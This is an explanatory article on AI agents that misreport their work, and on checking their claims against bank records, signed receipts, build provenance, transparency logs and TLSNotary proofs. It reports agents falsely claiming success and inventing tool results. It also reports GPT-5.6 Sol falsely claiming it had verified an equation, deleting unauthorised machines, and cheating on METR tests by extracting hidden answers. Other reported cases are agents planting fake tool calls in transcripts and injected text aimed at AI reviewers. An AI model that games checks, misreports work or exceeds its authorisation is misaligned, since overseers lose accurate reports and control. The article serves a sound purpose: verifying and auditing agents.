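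In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done," but it had uploaded the changes to the wrong copy of the project. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy," but the health check result was for the older version, which was still running.

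In both cases the evidence was real and the work was partly done. The mistake was like accepting a bank's accurate answer about the wrong account. A reviewer who asks only whether the tests passed will miss it. To catch it, the reviewer also has to ask which version the tests covered and where the result went.

### Invented results

Agents sometimes report a result that no tool gave them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent working through a travel booking. In the transcript, the agent twice described a confirmation page without taking the snapshot it needed to see the page. It then created two real Google Calendar events with a reservation number, flight times and the status "confirmed".

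The calendar events make this worse than a false sentence in a summary, because someone who opened the calendar a week later would find what looked like a second record of the booking. The events and the summary both came from the same unsupported claim, so the events add no evidence. The airline's own booking record would be independent evidence.

Such inventions often begin when a tool fails without returning an error. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) measured what agents do when a tool doesn't return the value they need. They asserted a value anyway, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the instructions. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure. Agents that received an explicit error generally reported the failure.

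The software around a model can also cause fabricated tool use. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined failed runs from 13 mostly older models and found fabricated tool use in 0% (GPT-4o) to 42.5% (a small Hermes model) of them. Among the proprietary models, no tool ran in 469 of these runs. In 462 of those, the model had written its tool request and its final answer in the same response. The software detected the final answer and ended the run before the tool could start, so the answer contained the result that the model had predicted. The same model could behave much better with a different interface.

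OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an incident from the company's own use of GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, but the script only inserted the known answer. According to OpenAI's automated monitor, Sol knew that it hadn't done the calculation and found the problem in the script only after somebody challenged it.

In another incident OpenAI describes, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that someone's unsaved changes may have been lost, so this isn't a clear case of a false report. But if those changes existed only in the working copies Sol removed, probably no outside record could show what was missing.

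### Scoring the final state

A reviewer can avoid many of these problems by ignoring the agent's message and looking at what the agent changed. Tau-bench, which Yao and colleagues published in 2024, is an early benchmark built on this idea. An agent handles customer-service requests from a simulated customer and uses tools to read and change the company's database. At the end, a program compares the database with the one a correct solution would have left. The agent scores 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. An agent that tells the customer "your refund has been processed" gets no credit if the database contains no refund.

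*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' messages with these scores, using published runs from the successor, tau2-bench. The 9,876 runs came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Agents succeeded in 78% of the airline and retail runs and 89% of the telecom runs.

In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs (36%), the agent claimed success in its last message. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Extra reasoning didn't prevent the Qwen model's false claims, because it tended to reason about why its action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

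Advani found the false claims by searching for phrases such as "successfully". This could miscount a truthful report of a refund in a run that failed for another reason. But he checked 200 failures by hand and agreed with the automatic labels in 91.5% of them, so miscounting probably doesn't explain much of the result.

Only 3% of failures in the telecom tasks ended in a false claim of success, compared with 45% for airlines and 47% for retail. The simulated telecom customer can also check the state of the system, so a false claim may be caught before the conversation ends. This would be encouraging if it held up elsewhere, since it suggests that a second party who can check the facts independently can keep an agent's reports honest. But the evidence comes from one type of task and 15 false claims, and Advani treats the idea only as a hypothesis.

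He also used AppWorld, which tests agents on simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. Some of the agents record "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Among 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent recorded success in 76%. The models were GPT-4o and others of about that age, so this figure is weak evidence about current ones.

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes tests of agents on websites that researchers had altered to make tasks harder. Four of the six text-based agents declared themselves finished in 99% to 100% of these runs, but 54% to 85% of the runs they declared finished had failed. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return to Amazon and received a forged message that the request had succeeded. It declared the job done without opening the order to check its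 status, much as a careless auditor accepts a clean reply without asking where it came from.

Scoring the final state can also miss procedural violations, such as an agent issuing a valid refund without the required policy check. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found such violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that tau-bench counted as successes. A reviewer checking the procedure still needs the transcript.

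The benchmark's designers also know in advance what the database should contain. A reviewer in ordinary work may know that a customer asked for a refund but not know the correct amount. The reviewer can confirm that the agent changed something, but still has to work out whether the change was right.

### AI systems as reviewers

Companies can't pay people to check every run, so many use another AI model as a judge. Advani gave five models the transcripts and asked whether the agent had finished the task. He measured how often a judge rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, where guessing gives 50%. The best judge reached 64%, when the agent's closing message had been removed. This fits his finding that judges took confident language as evidence of success.

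A simple program that looked for word patterns did better, at about 83%. If people could review only a tenth of the runs, they would catch 72% of the false successes using the program, compared with 13% using the best judge. But half of the program's alarms would be false, and an agent that learned to write differently might avoid detection.

Newer models may be much better at detecting unfaithful claims. Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra and gave it the agent's report, the transcript and a guide to typical discrepancies. It found 87% of the claims that human annotators had marked as unfaithful, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model found only 60% when the researchers simply asked it to look for unfaithful claims. These results aren't directly comparable with Advani's, because the tasks differ, but they suggest that his low scores aren't a permanent limit.

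AI judges also seem to do better when they have something definite to compare. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), two judges agreed only moderately on how to classify an agent's behaviour (0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When they compared the agent's answer with the known correct one, their agreement rose to 0.91.

### When the checking record is wrong

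All these comparisons treat the outside record as correct, but it can also be wrong. SWE-bench Pro is a coding benchmark in which an agent adds a feature to a real software project and is graded by hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro in February as the replacement for an older benchmark. The company withdrew the recommendation in July.

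OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains why. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. A researcher working with AI agents then judged 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken, while software engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. The true figure could be higher, because neither review examined the tasks the filter had passed.

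Some tests are too strict and reject working code because it doesn't follow a detail that the instructions never mentioned, so an agent that correctly reported success would appear to have made a false report. Other tests cover too little, so incomplete work passes and the benchmark confirms a false report. The engineers chose weak coverage as the most common problem in 9.4% of the tasks, and the AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%.

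The best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so at least 10 of those 80 percentage points come from broken tasks. Some of these passes may be good solutions that happened to satisfy a bad test, but some may not be solutions at all. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied answers from the projects' saved histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

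The research organisation METR (2026) ran into a related problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in another it used its trial submissions to find out what the hidden tests were.

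METR could treat these attempts in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and its work are the same in each row. The scorer could record that a submission passed, but not whether Sol had solved the problem or just found the answer. An auditor would face the same difficulty if managers could write in the bank's ledger. A passing score is good evidence only if the agent can't reach the scorer, or if somebody checks how the agent got the score.

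METR's usual method seems right for deciding whether to accept a piece of work, because a stolen answer isn't the work the reviewer asked for. It is less clearly right for measuring ability. Sol might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly, which would make 11.3 hours too low, and any cheating that METR missed would make it too high. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

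Agents may interfere with transcripts too. According to Smyth and colleagues, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, some of them put fake tool calls into their transcripts, which they expected the scorer to read. A log that an agent can edit is part of its self-report, whatever software created it.

### How common false reports are

The headline percentages from these studies are hard to compare because they have different denominators. The last column below makes them as comparable as possible.

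| Study | Setting | Headline figure | Share of all runs or reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Demanding file reviews | 80.4% of incomplete reviews | 54.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Developers' coding sessions | 37.2% of reports | 37.2% |
| Advani | Simulated customer service | 35.6% of failed runs | 6.2% |

The difference between 6% and 55% probably reflects the tasks and definitions more than the models' honesty. A customer-service agent that usually succeeds has few failures to misreport, while an agent with many files to process has many chances to skip one. Smyth and colleagues also counted silence about skipped files as misleading, whereas Advani counted only claims of success.

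Yang and colleagues come closest to studying ordinary use, but they say their rate isn't an estimate even for the whole SWE-chat collection. The developers had chosen to publish their logs and worked on public projects, so a company's private work might look different. The rate could be too high for other settings, or too low, since some claims remained unresolved and abandoned sessions may have left no logs. It also counts trivial and serious errors equally. One agent in their wider material reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10, which is much less harmful than saying that a missing fix is running.

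*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified 679 user-reported failures (10.3%) as agents misrepresenting what they had done. User complaints don't show how often agents do this, because people are more likely to write about an agent that deceived them than about one that finished the job, and they don't complain about false reports they haven't detected.

OpenAI has tried to forecast how a new model will behave in ordinary use by replaying past ChatGPT conversations with it. Using this method, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. This is some evidence of improvement, but ChatGPT conversations may differ a lot from long tasks in which an agent edits files and runs programs.

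The percentages also don't measure how often agents lie, because Smyth and colleagues deliberately defined a false claim without reference to intent. They suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, because the people or programs giving the rewards can't always tell whether the agent did the work. They didn't test that explanation, and some of the invented tool results clearly had a simpler cause in the software.

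## How a reviewer could query independent records of an agent's work

Many of an AI agent's actions leave a record somewhere the agent doesn't control, so a reviewer can ask for that record as an auditor asks a bank. Adapted from the audit rules, the method has five steps:

1. The reviewer chooses which claim to check.
2. The reviewer identifies the record holder, meaning the system or organisation outside the agent's control that holds a record of what happened.
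3. The reviewer finds the record holder's address without the agent's help, because a false address can defeat every later check, as it did at Peregrine.
4. The reviewer queries the record with credentials that the agent lacks.
5. The reviewer receives the answer by a path that the agent can't alter.

No published standard for agents seems to set out all five steps. Companies already do parts of this process when they compare a bank statement with their books or rerun tests on a separate machine. Other parts exist only in research papers and draft standards, and the rest has to be inferred by analogy with audit confirmations.

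*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) is the closest published proposal. Zhao argues that nobody can check a claim about an agent until it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. Once a claim does, the records may support it, contradict it or leave it undecidable. A reviewer should treat an undecidable claim like a nonresponse in an audit and not take the missing evidence as agreement.

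Zhao is less strict than the audit rules about how the answer reaches the reviewer. In the worked example, which uses invented records, the company's own departments export the logs, so an outside reviewer would still get the answer from the company under review. Zhao hasn't yet tested the method on real agents.

### Three claims and a payment the agent left out

Suppose the manufacturer uses an agent for office work. On Friday evening the agent reports that it paid 14 supplier invoices, changed the program that calculates delivery charges, which passed all 212 tests, and emailed a customer about a late order. It attaches a list of payments, the test output and a copy of the email. The agent supplied all of this itself, so the reviewer looks for records from other sources.

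| Claim | Record holder | Query | Reviewer's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 invoices paid | The bank | All outgoing payments from every account the agent could use, for the whole period it had access | Read-only login issued by the bank |
| 212 tests passed | A clean machine that the reviewer starts | Run the tests on the version the agent submitted | A copy of the code, on a machine the agent can't reach |
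| Customer emailed | The company's mail server | All messages sent from the agent's account in the same period | Read-only access to the delivery log |

The bank's list shows 15 payments. Fourteen match the agent's report, but the fifteenth was $9,300 to an account the agent never mentioned. If the reviewer had asked the bank only about the 14 reported payments, the bank would have truthfully confirmed all of them. Checking a bigger sample of the reported payments wouldn't have helped, because the unreported payment wasn't among them.

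Auditors compare records in both directions. They trace entries from the books to outside evidence to check that recorded events happened, and trace outside evidence to the books to check that nothing is missing. Zhao recommends the same comparison for agents.

The extra payment may have an innocent explanation, such as a colleague using the same account. Zhao describes a similar problem with email, where the mail server shows four messages from an agent's account but the agent's log contains only three. Since a person could also have used the account, a reviewer can't tell from the records who sent the fourth. The manufacturer could avoid both problems by giving the agent its own bank login and mailbox.

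The reviewer also needs to ask whoever issued the agent's credentials for a complete list of the accounts the agent could use, because the bank can't report a payment that the agent made with another provider's card.

For the 14 payments that match, the bank's record proves only that the money went to those account numbers. If a criminal sent the manufacturer an invoice with false bank details and the agent paid it, the agent's report and the bank's record would still agree. The reviewer should therefore compare the account numbers with a supplier list that the agent can't edit. Some payments may still be pending on Friday evening, and a bank may return others a few days later, so the reviewer may have to query the account again.

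The tests are different because no outside party recorded the agent's original run, so the reviewer has to create a new record by running them again. Checking that the total is still 212 isn't enough, because the agent could have deleted three failing tests and added three trivial ones. The reviewer should compare the tests themselves with those from before the agent's change. If all the tests pass, that proves the submitted version passes them on this machine. It doesn't prove that the agent's original run passed, that the tests cover the new delivery charges, or that the company is using this version.

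A failed test doesn't prove the report false either. Suppose each test fails by chance once in 1,000 runs, independently of the others. All 212 would then pass about 81% of the time (0.999^212), so about one in five runs of the full suite would show at least one failure even if the code were sound. The reviewer should decide in advance how many times to rerun a failing test.

The agent's program also runs during the tests, so it could print "212 passed" itself or end the run early with a signal that means success. The reviewer has to keep the tests and the software that counts the results where the program can't change them.

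A copy of the email in the "Sent" folder is weak evidence, because an agent with full access to a mailbox can usually put a message there without sending it. The mail server's delivery log can show that the customer's server accepted the message, but not that the customer read it, and the agent may have used the wrong address. The reviewer needs the mail server's own copy of the message to check what the agent wrote.

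If the agent also claims that a manager approved the email, the reviewer needs another record. In Zhao's example, an agent's log shows that a user confirmed an email in the agent's chat window. Company policy required approval from a separate authorisation server, but that server had no such approval. The chat confirmation came from the agent's own software, so it couldn't replace the missing approval.

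### Read-only accounts

Five techniques could carry the answers to a reviewer:

| Technique | Who signs the evidence | Use for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only account | Nobody, because the reviewer sees the record directly | Available now |
| Service receipt | Ideally the service that carried out the action | Proposals and early software |
| Build provenance | The platform that built or tested the software | Already in use for software, whoever wrote it |
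| Transparency log | The log's operator, often with outside witnesses | In use for website certificates, with draft standards for agents |
| Web-data proof | A notary, unless the reviewer takes part | Research demonstrations |

A read-only account is the simplest of these and needs no new technology. As with an auditor's direct access, the reviewer logs in from their own computer with credentials the bank issued, and finds the web address without the agent's help.

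This gives the reviewer good evidence of what the bank's records show at that moment for the accounts the login covers. A saved copy of the page proves little to anyone else, because the reviewer could have edited it.

The agent must not be able to get the reviewer's login. If the bank sends password-reset links to a shared finance mailbox that the agent sorts, the agent could reset the reviewer's password. It couldn't move money with a read-only login, but it could lock the reviewer out or see what the reviewer can see.

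An AI reviewer could also be manipulated by text that the agent wrote in payment references and emails, since that text could include instructions aimed at the reviewer. Those instructions could reach the reviewer even if the bank delivers the record unaltered. It would be safer to have an ordinary program match amounts and account numbers first, and to give the AI reviewer only the text it needs.

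### Signed receipts from service providers

A service can also give the agent's owner a signed receipt for each action. The service signs with a key that only it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the receipt came from the service and that nobody has changed it since.

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, describes a protocol for this called Sello. If the manufacturer's bank used it, a payment would work roughly as follows:

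1. The agent sends the payment instruction with an authorisation token, a digital permit that also contains the owner's public encryption key.
2. The bank checks the token and makes the payment.
3. The bank writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and the response. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes if the data changes.
4. The bank encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it, and publishes it in a public log.
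5. The owner searches the log for receipts linked to that token, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipts.

The agent can't forge a receipt because it doesn't have the bank's key. But the receipt only proves what the bank claims to have done, and a bank that colludes with the agent's operator could sign a false one.

The receipts would only partly help with the fifteenth payment. The owner would find 15 receipts and know that one was missing from the agent's report. But a hash doesn't reveal the amount or payee, and the receipts would include those details only if the bank added them in an optional field. The owner would still have to ask the bank where the $9,300 went.

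A receipt's independence depends largely on who signs it. According to Figuera's survey of similar projects, the agent's own platform signs in Agent Receipts, and a gateway the operator controls signs in AgentROA. A receipt signed by the agent's platform is still a self-report. Signet lets the receiving server sign as well, which is closer to an audit confirmation.

*Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), a working draft published through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, describes another format. Each receipt records who decided whether the agent could use a tool, what they decided, and when. A reviewer can check a receipt without contacting the issuer, but would have to contact the issuer to ask whether there are other receipts.

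Receipts also can't reveal actions that no participating service recorded. An agent that avoids those services leaves an empty log, as if it had done nothing, which Figuera calls the suppression attack. One possible remedy is for certain services to send regular signals while the agent is active, so that missing signals would raise suspicion. Figuera hasn't built this, and the agent's operator might be able to block the signals too.

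In May 2026 Figuera acknowledged that no service had adopted Sello and that none had a reason to. Regulators could require receipts, or payment companies could make them a condition of settling a transaction. Until something like this happens, a reviewer who wants the bank's evidence has to use the bank's ordinary records.

### Build provenance for the 212 tests

Build provenance is a record of who built a piece of software, what process they used and what went into it. SLSA's *Build* specification divides provenance into levels. At level 1 the record exists but is "trivial to bypass or forge". At level 2 a hosted build platform creates and signs it, which protects against tampering after the build. At level 3 the platform also keeps its signing key away from the build steps that users write.

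The in-toto project provides a common format for such signed statements. Its test-result statement has fields for the overall result, the configuration, and the names of the tests that passed, failed or gave warnings. In the example, a hosted platform could run the 212 tests and sign a statement that lists them and identifies the version of the program. This would help any of the manufacturer's customers who aren't allowed to see or run the code.

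Software projects already use SLSA and in-toto, which work the same way whether a person or an agent wrote the code. But an agent that can edit the build steps could replace the real tests with a script that prints "212 passed". At SLSA level 3, the script couldn't steal the signing key, but the platform would still sign a truthful record that it ran the script. The reviewer therefore has to compare the build configuration with the one the company approved. The signature also doesn't show whether the tests were any good.

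### Append-only transparency logs

A transparency log makes it hard for anyone to change old entries unnoticed. The log's operator hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. This hash, called the root, changes if any entry changes.

The operator can prove that a payment receipt is in a log of one million entries by supplying only about 20 other hashes (log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9). The reviewer combines them with the receipt's own hash and checks that the result equals the root. A similar proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in the older one. Outside witnesses can sign the root, so the operator can't easily show different logs to different people.

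Websites already depend on this technique. *Right to History*, a 2026 proposal to log agent actions in the same way, notes that Certificate Transparency protects billions of certificates that identify websites. The proposal also cites earlier research in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof.

For agents, the standards are less mature. In June 2026 the IETF published *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), a general architecture for logging signed statements about supply chains. Two individual drafts adapt it to agents. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes that someone independent of the operator keep the records, because operators can change their own logs. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) describes records of what an agent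 "was recorded as doing". That wording is right, because a log preserves what somebody recorded, whether or not it happened. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes using a blockchain to protect agents' logs, which has the same limit.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied harnesses, the software that runs an agent and usually writes its log. One harness was made to leave out a model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. It protected its log with a hash chain, in which each entry contains a hash of the one before. The chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the log after the harness wrote it. A separate record kept outside the harness revealed the omission or invention in every run.

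Zhao proves that a reviewer can't establish that a log is complete from the log alone. Suppose that in one case the agent made 14 payments and logged them all, and in another it made 15 but logged only 14. The log is identical in both cases, so no method that reads only the log can tell them apart. A reviewer using such a method who accepted the log as complete in the first case would also have to accept it in the second, where a payment is missing.

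A log's operator can also hide entries. In Figuera's example, a log contains 20 matching receipts but returns only 10, all of which pass every check. The owner could guard against this by downloading the whole log or by having services publish to several independent logs.

### Proofs of what a website showed

Sometimes a reviewer can't get a login. Suppose a supplier wants proof that the manufacturer's agent has paid it, but the bank won't let the supplier view the manufacturer's account. The manufacturer can send a copy of the bank's web page, but the manufacturer could have edited the copy.

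The encryption on the bank's website doesn't solve this, because the bank and its customer use the same secret keys during a secure connection. TLSNotary's *FAQ* explains that the customer can therefore change the data afterwards and calculate a new checksum that fits it. The customer can be confident that the data came from the bank, but can't use the connection to prove it to anyone else.

TLSNotary is software that lets a second party take part in the connection to the bank's website, without the bank having to change anything. The manufacturer and the supplier jointly run the customer's side, using a cryptographic method that prevents either from completing the connection alone. Only the manufacturer can read the page, but it can then reveal the line with the supplier's payment and hide the rest. The supplier can check that the line came from the bank's website.

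If the supplier can't be online at the time, a notary can take its place and sign a statement that the supplier checks later. The supplier has to trust the notary, which TLSNotary (2026) describes as "just a verifier you didn't run yourself." According to TLSNotary (2025), the idea began with people selling Bitcoin, who wanted proof from a bank's website that the buyer had paid.

The main weakness of these proofs for reviewing an agent's work is that the party making the proof chooses what to show. The manufacturer, or an agent acting for it, could prove all 14 reported payments and never reveal the fifteenth. That may not matter to a supplier that cares only about its own invoice, but a reviewer who wants to know everything the agent did needs the whole list of payments.

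*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes a trading agent that used TLSNotary to prove that each trading decision came from the AI model it was supposed to use. The proofs were meant to stop the company hosting the agent from secretly replacing its decisions, so the design trusts the model's provider but not the host. The paper acknowledges that the host can still choose which results to reveal and can present old proofs as new. An old proof of payment could therefore hide that the bank later returned the money.

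The proofs also slow the agent down. In tests, the first message to a model took 16% to 77% longer than usual. By the 32nd, a message took about two to eight times as long as usual, because the growing conversation had to pass through the proof system again with each message. A delay of a few seconds wouldn't matter for 14 invoices, but it could for an agent that makes thousands of quick requests.

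PSE, the group that develops TLSNotary, said it planned a version ready for ordinary commercial use for the second half of 2026 and had paused work on supporting the newest version of the web's encryption protocol. PSE was also reviewing a proxy mode, in which an intermediary relays the encrypted traffic instead of taking part in the encryption. This mode is faster but requires more trust.

### Who could override the record

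Auditors who use an electronic confirmation platform have to ask whether the audited company could override the platform's controls. A reviewer of an agent's work has to ask the same question about both the agent and the company that operates it.

The agent might be able to delete log entries, add false ones, or act without going through the logging service. The reviewer can test some of this by trying to change the log with the agent's credentials. The reviewer should also check whether the agent can give itself more permissions. For example, an agent that administers the company's mail server should be treated as able to change that server's log.

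The operating company can usually change logs on its own servers, but whether this matters depends on the reviewer. A manager at the manufacturer checking the company's own agent can reasonably rely on a mail log kept by the IT department, but a customer in a dispute with the manufacturer can't, because the IT department works for the manufacturer.

Dai and colleagues examined 16 frameworks for running agents and found that none keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software itself. Three keep an append-only log, but the same software writes it, and the other thirteen keep nothing comparable. Records can be incomplete even when the operator is honest. In 19 of 28 runs, an unaltered copy of SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left some of the model's tool requests out of its records.

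As a remedy, they tested a second record, or ledger, kept outside the harness. It captures everything that passes between the harness and the model, the programs the harness starts, and the files the harness changes. In one set of tests, the researchers fixed the rules for comparing the two records before any runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

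They also tried to prevent the harness from bypassing the ledger. The harness had no permission to write to the ledger and could reach the outside only through the logging service. A reviewer would want to see controls like these tested in practice.

In another test, software changed failing test results into passing ones before they reached the model or the harness's record. The ledger's copy of the model's messages contained the same false results. But the ledger also recorded the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes to signal success or failure. The exit code revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to hide. A similar check could help with the 212 tests, although a program written by the agent might return a false exit code.

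If the company operating an agent also runs the ledger, it can rewrite the ledger. The researchers therefore asked the model's provider for its stored copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly. The provider's copies are a useful check if the provider is independent of the operator, but when an AI company runs its own agent on its own model, those copies are just another internal record.

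These results come from coding tasks that lasted at most seven minutes, so longer and more varied work may be harder to check. The ledger shows what an agent did on one machine and what it sent to the model, so a reviewer can't use it to confirm that the bank completed a payment.

Regulators want better logs, but haven't settled who should write them. The EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Zhao notes that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. In the United States, a cybersecurity centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology has called for logs that agents can't tamper with, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). A company could meet that request and still be able to alter the logs itself.

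### Cost, sampling and privacy

The computing and storage requirements seem manageable. Figuera measured about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to check one, not counting network time. Dai and colleagues' ledger needs at least 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checks, though their implementation used 2.78 times as much. The larger burden is probably staff time, since somebody has to investigate each payment that doesn't match and each test that fails.

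Reviewers don't need to sample when a program can compare complete lists. Matching 15 or 15,000 payments takes very little effort once the bank's data is available. Sampling makes more sense for work that a person has to read, such as emails to customers.

Suppose an agent sends 1,000 emails a week and describes 2% of them falsely in its reports. A reviewer who reads 50 at random has about a 64% chance of finding at least one false description (1 − 0.98^50). Reading 149 raises the chance to 95%. The reviewer should draw the sample from the mail server's list, because the agent's list may leave emails out. The reviewer should also choose the sample after the agent has reported, so that the agent can't take extra care with the emails under review. A random sample is likely to miss a single serious mistake, so it makes sense to also read every email that promises a refund or goes to a new recipient.

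Asking for complete records creates a privacy problem. The manufacturer's full bank statement may show salaries and payments for an employee's medical care. A complete log of an agent's work can contain personal data, the text of its tasks and details of its permissions, which makes it an attractive target for thieves. If the agent had a separate bank account, the reviewer could see every payment from that account without seeing the payroll.

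Zhao suggests that the independent record keep only the fields needed for the decision, and that companies limit who can read it and for how long. These limits may make unexpected problems harder to find. A log with only recipients and times can show that the agent sent an extra email, but not that it sent a customer's personal details to the right person by mistake. Encrypted records can still reveal some information. In Sello, the public can't read the receipts but can see which service signed each one and which receipts share a token.

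### Actions without a record and judgements no record can settle

Some actions leave no trace outside the agent's own machine. The agent might read a confidential file, or delete unsaved work that existed nowhere else, as GPT-5.6 Sol may have done. Companies have to prepare for this by automatically copying files before the agent starts and by sending important actions through a service the agent doesn't control. If no such record exists, the reviewer can honestly give only Zhao's verdict of "undecidable". The company can then decide whether to let the agent do that kind of work at all.

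Independent records also can't show whether the agent's decisions were good. The mail server can supply the exact text of the email to the customer, but a person has to decide whether the apology was adequate and the new delivery date realistic. Zhao gives the example of a rule that an agent must not disclose any identifying information. Checking it requires someone to interpret the text, because a name may be harmless in one message and reveal a patient's identity in another. A record of approval can show that a manager agreed to an action, but not that the manager understood it.

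The reviewer still benefits from reading the server's copy of the email, since the agent's summary might leave out the sentence that matters. The bank can confirm that the agent paid a supplier's invoice in full, but someone who knows the order has to decide whether the manufacturer should have withheld the money because half the goods arrived broken.
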